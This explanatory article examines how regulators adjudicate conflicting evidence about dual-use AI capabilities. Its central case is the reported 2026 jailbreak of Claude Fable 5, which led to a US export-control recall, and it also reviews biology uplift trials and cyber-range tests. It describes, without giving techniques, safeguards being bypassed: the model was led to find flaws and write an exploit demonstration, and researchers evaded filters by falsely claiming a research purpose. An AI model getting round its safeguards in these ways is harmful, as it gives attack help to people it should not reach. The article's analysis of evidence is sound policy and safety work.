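# How regulators adjudicate disputed evidence about dual-use AI capabilities

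## What has to be decided, and who decides it?

A dual-use AI capability is something a model can do that serves both beneficial and harmful ends, such as finding flaws in software or advising on laboratory biology. Governments and the companies that build the most capable models have to decide whether to release them, to whom, and occasionally whether to withdraw one. They often have to make these decisions with conflicting evidence about the danger.

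A request that an AI model find and fix the flaws in a program's source code could come from the program's maintainers, who want to repair it, or from a thief who wants to break into the computers that run it. Both could use the same words, and both would get the same answer, such as that a function never checks the length of its input, along with a corrected version. Even the correction helps the thief, who can use it to work out the original flaw and attack everyone who has not yet installed the repair. A request for code that demonstrates the attack would not distinguish a thief from a defender either, since professional security testers write such code for a living. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes much the same request as the jailbreak behind the export-control order of 12 June 2026. The order led Anthropic, an American AI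 developer, to withdraw its model Claude Fable 5.

In a later post on the model's cyber safeguards, Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful security work differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The model's output shows neither. Users can claim authorisation in the prompt whether or not they have it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned review of the science, describes researchers who got past filters on biological and chemical information by claiming to need it for legitimate research. It also describes a chemistry case in which researchers made trivial changes to a tool designed to make molecules less toxic, so that it made them more toxic.

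### Four claims that disputes run together

People who call a model too dangerous to release are usually making four claims at once:

- The model has the capability.
- Users can reach the capability despite the safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and limits on access that a developer puts in the way.
- Reaching it gives users uplift: they do better at the task than they would with the other tools available.
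- The uplift leads to harm.

Evidence for any one of these is weak evidence for the next, and each calls for a different kind of inquiry.

Developers and outside institutes test a model's capabilities by setting it tasks, often comparing its results with those of experts. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. A success like that is good evidence that the model can do the task, unless the answers had leaked into its training data. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may not have brought out the model's best performance. Bengio and colleagues note that third parties who built extra software around some models reportedly got stronger cyber performance than the pre-release tests had measured.

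Access to a capability depends on the product as well as the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 shares one underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which the company released with fewer safeguards to a small number of trusted partners. A test of what the underlying model can do therefore cannot show what a Fable 5 user can get from it. That requires red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the safeguards to look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past them. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class, so a narrow one supports only a narrow claim about access. Finding no jailbreak does not prove that the safeguards are secure, because, according to Bengio and colleagues, flaws frequently escape red teams, particularly those with limited access or resources. With an open-weight model, whose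 parameters anyone can download, there is little left to test, since an attacker can run it offline and out of the developer's sight.

The most direct evidence of uplift comes from studies that compare how people do at a task with the model and without it, for instance with only an internet connection. These studies are hardest to run for the most dangerous tasks. A researcher who measured how far a model helps people make a weapon might break national-security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. The results so far conflict. Bengio and colleagues report one recent study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks for acquiring a bioweapon. Earlier studies had found small effects or none, but they used small samples and models that newer ones soon overtook.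 For software flaws, an easier check is to give the same code to older models and see whether they find the same flaw. The result depends on which models and tools are compared, and so does any estimate of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people can already do.

Evidence of actual harm comes only after a model is in use, from incident reports and from threat intelligence gathered by security firms and developers. This evidence is also hard to interpret. If reported attacks increase, AI may have helped the attackers, or defenders may have become better at detecting attacks. Before release, there are only arguments about what an attacker would need besides the model. In biology, some experts hold that obtaining equipment and regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures remain serious obstacles for a novice. If they are right, a model could have the capability, lack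 effective safeguards and give real uplift on written tasks, and harm might still not follow.

Parties to these disputes often talk past one another because they answer one claim with evidence about another. Anthropic's main reply to the reported jailbreak of Fable 5 was that other public models could find the same flaws. That reply concerns uplift, while the report of a jailbreak concerns access, so both may be true.

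### Hazard, risk and the two errors

Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A capability on its own is at most a hazard. To say how large a risk it poses, one also has to judge access, uplift and harm, and estimate at least roughly how likely they are in combination.

Developers' rules still mostly depend on capability. Many developers set a capability threshold, a level of ability fixed in advance at which they must add protections. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk. It says such a threshold does not necessarily replace an estimate of risk and can imply a tolerance for risk without stating it. One remedy, which it credits to Koessler and colleagues,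 is to define thresholds directly by likelihood and impact. But estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions, and Raman and colleagues expect them to yield a very broad range, whereas a regulator needs a single cutoff. Capability is easier to measure, so institutions understandably fall back on it. Whoever sets the threshold is still judging how much risk is acceptable, and should state that judgement.

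An institution that decides on evidence like this can err by restricting a harmless model or by releasing a dangerous one. Both errors can weaken security, since restricting a harmless model deprives defenders of a tool. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions can slow the spread of defensive technology and so weaken national security. They call the general problem an evidence dilemma, because early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

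The same trade-off applies to single prompts. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests, and it sets them to block some probably innocent requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic said that when it tightened them in June to stop the reported jailbreak, they also began to flag more harmless coding and debugging work. With evidence of a given quality, reducing one kind of error increases the other, so reducing both requires better evidence.

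Two legal terms describe how an institution chooses between the errors. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before the institution acts. Criminal courts in the English tradition require proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict, while civil courts generally ask only which account is more probable. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

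The sensible standard depends on what the errors cost. Suppose, to simplify, that a model is either dangerous or harmless, and that an institution puts the probability that it is dangerous at *p*. Restricting a harmless model costs *B*, and releasing a dangerous one costs *D*. Restriction then has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as *p* > *B* / (*B* + *D*).

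If *D* is nine times *B*, the institution should restrict the model whenever it thinks the chance of danger is above 10%, which is far below the standard of proof in a civil court. If *B* and *D* are equal, it should restrict the model only when danger is more likely than not. There are no agreed figures for *B* or *D*, so the formula can't be used to decide actual cases. But it shows why two officials who interpret the same test results the same way can still disagree about whether to restrict the model.

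The burden of proof matters most when test results are unclear, as they often are. Before it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons. But it could not rule out that further testing would find such evidence, so it applied the stricter protections. In effect, the burden was on showing that the model was safe. The American executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, disclaims any authority for a mandatory licence or preclearance before a developer releases a model. Under that order, a developer has nothing to prove, and the burden falls on whoever wants to stop a release. Ten days later, the government used export controls to stop one.

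### The possible decisions

The choice is wider than release or no release. Five kinds of decision recur, and an institution may take several of them about one model:

- Classify the model, that is, put it in a category that brings further scrutiny or protections. The June executive order creates one such category, the "covered frontier model", for models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.
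- Release it with safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.
- Limit it to vetted users. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5. Two months before, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the company had judged an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at finding vulnerabilities for general release.
- Delay it while testing goes on. The executive order provides for a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.
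- Recall it after release.

These decisions do not all require the same evidence. Evidence of capability is enough to classify a model. The choice between releasing it to everyone and only to vetted users depends mainly on whether the safeguards work. A recall takes a tool away from people who already rely on it, so one would expect the institution ordering it to have evidence of uplift or harm as well. The evidence needed also depends on how easily a decision can be reversed. A regulator can end a delay within a day if the worry proves unfounded, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

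### The deciders

Developers decide first. Each member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Each company decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold and which safeguards suffice, and it has to weigh the benefit to defenders. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

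In the United States, the Commerce Department administers export controls, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered frontier models after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. It was renamed in the autumn of 2026 and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November Associated Press report in La Nación. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. States also legislate. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to share information about risks in some cases.

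The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models but has no power to block a release. Anthropic says UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. China's regulators have the AI Safety Governance Framework, now in its second version.

Almost none of these bodies is a tribunal with rules of evidence. A court tells the parties what the case is, lets each test the other's evidence, applies a burden and standard of proof set before the dispute began, and gives reasons that a higher court can review. Little of this is visible in American practice in 2026. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had not publicly disclosed the June order, and Anthropic said that the letter it received gave no specific details of the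 national-security concern. The executive order gives developers no rights they could enforce against the government. Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August, but the White House had still not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

Some of this secrecy has a reason, since publishing a jailbreak or a test of attack skills can help an attacker. But a government could still say which claim it considered proven, or how strong it considered the evidence. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that decisions of such consequence should be explained in public, and that this is not happening. Adjudicating a dispute about a dual-use capability therefore means reaching a decision on conflicting evidence by whatever procedure the institution has, which is a looser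 meaning than the term has in court.

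## What happened in the dispute over Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, withdrew it that Friday under an order from the Commerce Department, and restored it on 1 July. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to stop a commercial AI model that the public was already using. The evidence about the government's reasons is poor. Most of it comes from Anthropic, unnamed people who spoke to reporters, and a presidential adviser's social media post.

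### Release and recall

*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company told the government about the launch several times beforehand and that officials did not object. *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, a Financial Express article that draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the administration and UK AISI had both reviewed the model before the launch. Anthropic says that the two governments, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Amazon sold the model through its cloud business and, when announcing it to customers, said it had strong safeguards.

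Within days, Amazon warned the government that its researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite those safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to the press reports that Nolan collected. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, but Axios did not name them or say what they reported.

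Amazon's reason for running the test is still unclear. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the effort lasted nearly 24 hours, which would mean it began almost as soon as Amazon called. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details.

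These accounts agree that the government asked before it ordered and that Anthropic did not comply, but they differ on how long officials tried to persuade the company and how much they explained. According to Politico, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him that he was making a bad decision. Anthropic's public statement that night did not mention any request for a voluntary withdrawal.

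Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg News quoted from a copy of the letter in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), available from News Times. Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any "foreign person" in the United States, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited laws that allow export controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but he gave no basis for the restriction.

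Anthropic had foreign employees and no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m. Officials seem to have intended this. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a newsletter commentary by thezvi, cites the Wall Street Journal as reporting that officials confirmed the order was a way to force a full withdrawal.

### Eighteen days of talks

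Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. More than 120 security and technology professionals had already protested the order in an open letter, dated 14 June, to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. They asked the government to lift the controls and commit to a new process for assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised the letter. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that the signatories argued that the Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and that taking the best tools from defenders while adversaries advance is dangerous.

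The letter is good evidence of what defenders think they need. But only one signer, Katie Moussouris, is known to have read Amazon's report, so the letter is weak evidence about Amazon's finding. The letter is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model.

Meanwhile, the order left developers' automated work frozen partway through, and companies switched to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon*. Thezvi quotes reports that British prime minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British people and companies and that the administration refused. One concern was that the order also shut out the testers at UK AISI.

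On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick. In the letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked which technical evaluations the order was based on, who had carried them out and what evidentiary threshold the department had applied. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They wanted answers by 26 June. The department does not appear to have published any.

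On 26 June, Lutnick sent Anthropic a partial approval. He said that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" (the danger that a controlled product reaches people who are not supposed to have it) and that appropriate safeguards were in place. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time.

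Over 100 American companies and federal agencies were on the list, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. About 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier in the month, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place for four more days. Axios reported on 27 June that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to approve the model's return, while other agencies had already decided it could return safely. The agencies apparently disagreed about the evidence, and the government published neither view.

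The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick's full X post, which said the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Mythos 5 remained available only to the approved American organisations while Anthropic continued negotiating access for its other partners, some of them foreign.

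### The government's case

Officials said very little on the record. Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesman, said only that the department had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security". David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the fullest account in a post on X on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the opening, where Sacks says he is giving what he believes to be true after conversations inside and outside government. The post is a well-placed adviser's summary rather than an official finding.

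According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. The administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, Amodei declined, and the administration "reluctantly" issued the order. Sacks argued that it is hard not to call a bypass serious if it lets someone operate a cyberweapon. He added that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

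This argument does not depend on Amazon's examples being dangerous, because a technique that gets past the filters on a minor task might also get past them on a serious one. Thezvi rejects the argument but describes it fairly, saying that if a bear gets out of its cage and eats only flowers, the problem is still that the bear is out. Officials also had about a day to decide, while the model was on public sale.

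The same reasoning is a partial answer to Anthropic's point that other models could do what Amazon had made Fable 5 do. An official told Axios that the government did not see those models as national-security threats because none reached the level of Mythos. If so, someone who got past their safeguards would gain access to less dangerous capabilities.

Amazon's involvement is harder to weigh. According to aicentral's *Investor and Informant*, Amazon has invested more than $8 billion in Anthropic, hosts its models and sells competing ones that the order did not affect. Amazon stood to lose from a shutdown as an investor and a seller of Fable 5, which makes its warning more credible, but it also stood to gain as a seller of rival models. Its motives matter less because Anthropic has confirmed that the technique worked.

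Nolan and Financial Express both wrote, citing Semafor, that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the method Amazon found. The Semafor article, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), instead cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected such a group had gained access to Mythos. It is unclear which group this was, how it got in or how the White House learned of it. Anthropic says the White House never raised the matter in their talks about the jailbreak and the order.

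The suspicion was plausible, since outsiders had used information from a data breach to reach the restricted Mythos model in April, according to Tom's Hardware. It would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5. A leak of Mythos might be a reason to take Mythos 5 from trusted partners, but a way around Fable 5's safeguards is not, because those partners already had Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards. Lutnick's later concern with diversion is also consistent with the suspicion. But a leak would be evidence about how well Anthropic and its partners guarded Mythos, not about whether Fable 5's filters worked.

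### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that Amazon had found something real but minor. In its statement of 12 June, it said that the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few simple, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It also said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so if one such jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release new models.

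Anthropic also objected to the procedure. The government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, so the company had to infer the case against it from a report it believed was the basis for the order. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a statutory process grounded in technical facts.

By 30 June Anthropic had a fuller comparison, in which Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable 5. Fable 5 had written a demonstration of an attack for only one of the flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried produced the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

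Anyone with Amazon's test material could check this, but Amazon does not appear to have published its report. Anthropic had a great deal at stake, since it had filed confidentially to go public only weeks before, at a valuation of more than $900 billion.

The closest thing to an outside check is Moussouris's reading of the report in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, a firm she runs that helps organisations deal with reported software flaws. She writes that Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and on new code with flaws they had planted. In her view, Fable 5 helped them with the ordinary finding, fixing and testing that defenders do every day, and the researchers had to do manual work to get test scripts out of it.

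Anthropic chose Moussouris and showed her the report privately. She also has a long-standing position on the subject, having spent years negotiating exemptions from an international export-control agreement for defensive security work. But she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, so she was criticising a department she advises. Kahn reports that an unnamed source told Axios the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", but this does not address what she said about the report. Thezvi, writing a few days after the order, had seen nobody claim that she had the facts wrong.

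However, her conclusion that there was no bypass goes further than Anthropic's own view that the finding was a minor jailbreak. The scripts she describes as tests for repairs may be the same code that Anthropic says demonstrated an attack, because one way to test a repair is to try the attack and see whether it fails. In a later list of what Fable 5's classifiers should stop, Anthropic classes fixing simple or known flaws as harmless and developing exploits as high-risk. By that list, most of what Amazon obtained was harmless or nearly so, but the one demonstration at least resembled something Anthropic meant to block.

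Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This would be awkward for the government, since CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order. But CAISI does not appear to have published its findings, and its opinion is known only through Anthropic, whose product it was testing. Safeguards can also be very strong in general and still have the gap that Amazon found.

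Amazon's public position is only a little more informative. Amy Herzog, the security chief of its cloud division, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's testers had worked with Anthropic to improve the protections. She believed Fable 5 now gave adversaries no significant new security capabilities. She did not describe the report or say whether the original version had given them any. Amazon was about to put the model back on sale when she wrote this.

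### Which of the four claims did anyone test?

The public evidence covers capability, access, uplift and harm very unevenly.

Both sides assumed the capability existed. Anthropic had advertised it, and Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that UK AISI uses to test hacking ability. But *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's documentation. Amazon's examples did not test the capability that worried officials, which was finding difficult flaws and combining them into a complete attack without human help.

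Amazon tested access to only one kind of behaviour. Sacks wrote as though the technique unlocked Mythos's full cyber capabilities. Moussouris's description gives no sign that it did, and nobody has publicly reported trying it on the harder tasks. Anthropic's thousands of hours of red-teaming make a universal jailbreak less likely, but the testers don't seem to have found this technique before launch, so their work doesn't show which capabilities it unlocked.

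Anthropic's best evidence was on uplift. Weaker models could also find the flaws in Amazon's material, so the outputs Amazon obtained gave an attacker nothing new. But a test that every model passes cannot show which model is stronger, so the comparison does not show what the same technique would have produced on flaws that only Mythos can find.

Nobody has reported any harm. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received no report of a worrying jailbreak that led to a harmful result. The only allegation of misuse is the suspected Chinese access, which concerns Mythos, and no public evidence supports it.

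Thezvi proposes a fairly simple experiment that could have settled the question of uplift. It would use valuable real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos had been able to find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had not. Testers who don't know where the flaw is would attack the software, some using Fable 5 with Amazon's technique and others using the two weaker models.

The experiment would be better with many such flaws, equal time and computing budgets, and a further group using Mythos 5 to confirm that the flaws can be found under test conditions. Suppose there were 20 flaws, and the testers with Mythos 5 found 16 while those with Opus 4.8 found one. If the testers with Fable 5 also found one, the bypass gave no meaningful uplift, and Anthropic was right. If they found 12, the bypass gave substantial uplift, and the government was right to worry, even if Amazon's own examples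 were trivial. A result in between would leave room for argument, but the argument would be about how much uplift the bypass gave, which is the relevant question. The result would cover only this technique. The testers would have to keep the unrepaired flaws secret, but they could publish the totals safely.

The government and Anthropic had everything they needed to do this during the 18 days of talks, and they may have done something like it in private.

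### The new classifier and the end of the order

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour that Amazon had reported. The company says that the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too general to help an attacker. Anthropic's figure covers only the technique in the report, so it does not show how well the classifier would work against an attacker who varied the approach.

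Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defence. If Anthropic's figure is right, her first prediction seems to have been wrong. Her second seems to have been at least partly right, since the new classifier also flags more harmless requests.

Anthropic has not said how many more requests the new classifier blocks, and the available baselines are rough. At launch, the company said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never fell back to Opus 4.8, the older model that answers blocked requests, according to a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Neither figure measures the new classifier's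 effect, because both predate it, and they are hard to compare because one counts users' sessions and the other counts test tasks.

The fallback limits the inconvenience to honest users, who get a weaker answer instead of a refusal. But the fallback model, Opus 4.8, is one of the models that found the same flaws as Fable 5 in Anthropic's comparison. The classifier therefore adds much security only if the technique would also have worked on harder flaws than those in Amazon's report, which nobody has publicly tested.

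The government's decision to lift the order also doesn't show who was right. It would probably have lifted the order whether the bypass was dangerous until the classifier blocked it or the government's own experts found that it had never been dangerous. Anthropic had also offered earlier government access to its models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Officials who mainly wanted such commitments would have lifted the order once they got them.

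Some critics suspected that the order had a different motive, because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a quarrel over military use of its models. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against the company or extreme hawkishness. Sacks denied any connection between the order and the quarrel. OpenAI, which had no such quarrel, limited the release of GPT-5.6 later in June at the administration's request, which somewhat supports his denial.

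When Lutnick approved the limited return of Mythos 5, Wingrove and Metz reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. Lutnick did not explain it in his post four days later announcing the end of the controls, either.

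## Why do tests of the same capability disagree?

Two studies from February 2026 gave similar AI models to people with little biology experience and compared their performance with that of people who had only the internet. In one study, the people with AI were about four times as accurate. In the other, they completed the main set of tasks no more often than the people without it. Both results can be right, because the first study tested problem-solving on a computer and the second tested laboratory work.

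Many disputes about dangerous capabilities arise because testers use one word, such as "virology" or "hacking", for quite different tasks, let the model use different amounts of computing, and define success differently. The five most common kinds of evidence bear on different claims about capability, access, uplift and harm.

| Kind of evidence | What it measures | How it tends to err | Claim it can support |
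|---|---|---|---|
| Question benchmarks | Whether the model answers set questions correctly | Overstates practical help to a novice; understates ability if the computing budget is small | Capability |
| Expert red-teaming | Whether skilled people can get past the safeguards | Understates access, because testers miss some jailbreaks | Access |
| Controlled uplift trials | How much better people do with the model than without it | Either way, depending on the participants, the models and what the trial supplies | Uplift |
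| Simulated attack ranges | Whether the model can carry out a whole attack on a practice network | Overstates ability against defended networks; understates it if the budget is small | Capability |
| Incidents | What happened outside a test | Misses whatever nobody notices or reports | Harm, and sometimes capability |

### Biology on screen and in the laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test is a widely used set of 322 questions about practical laboratory work, such as why an experiment has failed. eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns* reports that in 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models score 55% to 61%, about level with teams of top virologists, and that such results influenced developers' decisions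 to add safeguards.

These scores are good evidence that the models contain a lot of practical virology knowledge, but not that a novice could use it. Experts write the questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. The comparison with experts also depends on the experts' working conditions. The expert scores in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) come from people who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues. A virologist with a failed experiment would usually have longer and could ask someone.

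Zhang and colleagues also tested novices, on eight sets of biology problems that took up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a scientific background worked on some problems with AI and on others without it. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, did longer coding tasks either with AI or without it. Overall, the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

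But the models often did even better on their own. On the virology test, according to Hindustan Times, the assisted novices scored 28%, well below o3's own score, even though o3 was one of the models they could use. The participants evidently weren't using the models to their full ability.

In the laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people, mostly undergraduates, into a group with internet access and a group that also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without instruction on tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The preregistered main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

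Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four (p = 0.759).

The main result gives no evidence of uplift and only weak evidence against it. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few in either group did that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, their trial would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

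The other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, and they got there about six days sooner. More of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit happens to be the same as for the main result, but it comes from a different calculation.)

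The researchers added this pooled analysis after the fact because so few participants had finished, and it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance. Its interval is compatible with no effect but makes a very large effect unlikely for these participants and these models. A regulator could fairly cite the trial against a claim that the chatbots of mid-2025 made novices five times as good at laboratory work, but not as evidence that the chatbots gave no uplift.

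The trial's results are harder to apply to the models regulators now have to judge. Participants had access to models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, but GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the end. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. More skilled people might ask better questions and catch more errors. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

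In other ways the trial was easier than real life. It supplied an equipped laboratory and materials, and simplified some tasks. The models also ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured uplift for people who already had access.

The models probably don't explain the difference between the two studies, since both offered o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Manual skill is one likely explanation. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Another likely explanation is bad advice, since the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents for the DNA task. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarises an analysis of the participants' transcripts by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, which also found that the models frequently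 gave incorrect advice.

How long the result holds depends partly on which explanation matters more. Newer models will probably give fewer wrong answers, but they may do little to help someone who keeps contaminating the cells.

Neither study measured harm, and nobody could ethically run a trial that did. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters predicted the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a future repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift. They evidently expected the risk of an outbreak to rise more slowly than uplift, but nobody can check that judgement yet.

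### Practice networks without defenders

In cybersecurity, testers can let a model attempt something close to the real task without hurting anyone. A cyber range is a simulated network with flaws for an attacker to find. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that ends in full control of the network.

In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the whole attack, did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

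A standard test for small samples gives a p-value of about 0.37 for the difference between 3 and 6 successes in 10 attempts, so these figures alone don't show that the model had improved. But the newer checkpoint also completed UK AISI's other range, a simulated industrial plant, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had never completed it, so the improvement was probably real. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's partners received the newer checkpoint too, so anyone who relied on the April figures would have underestimated the model those partners had.

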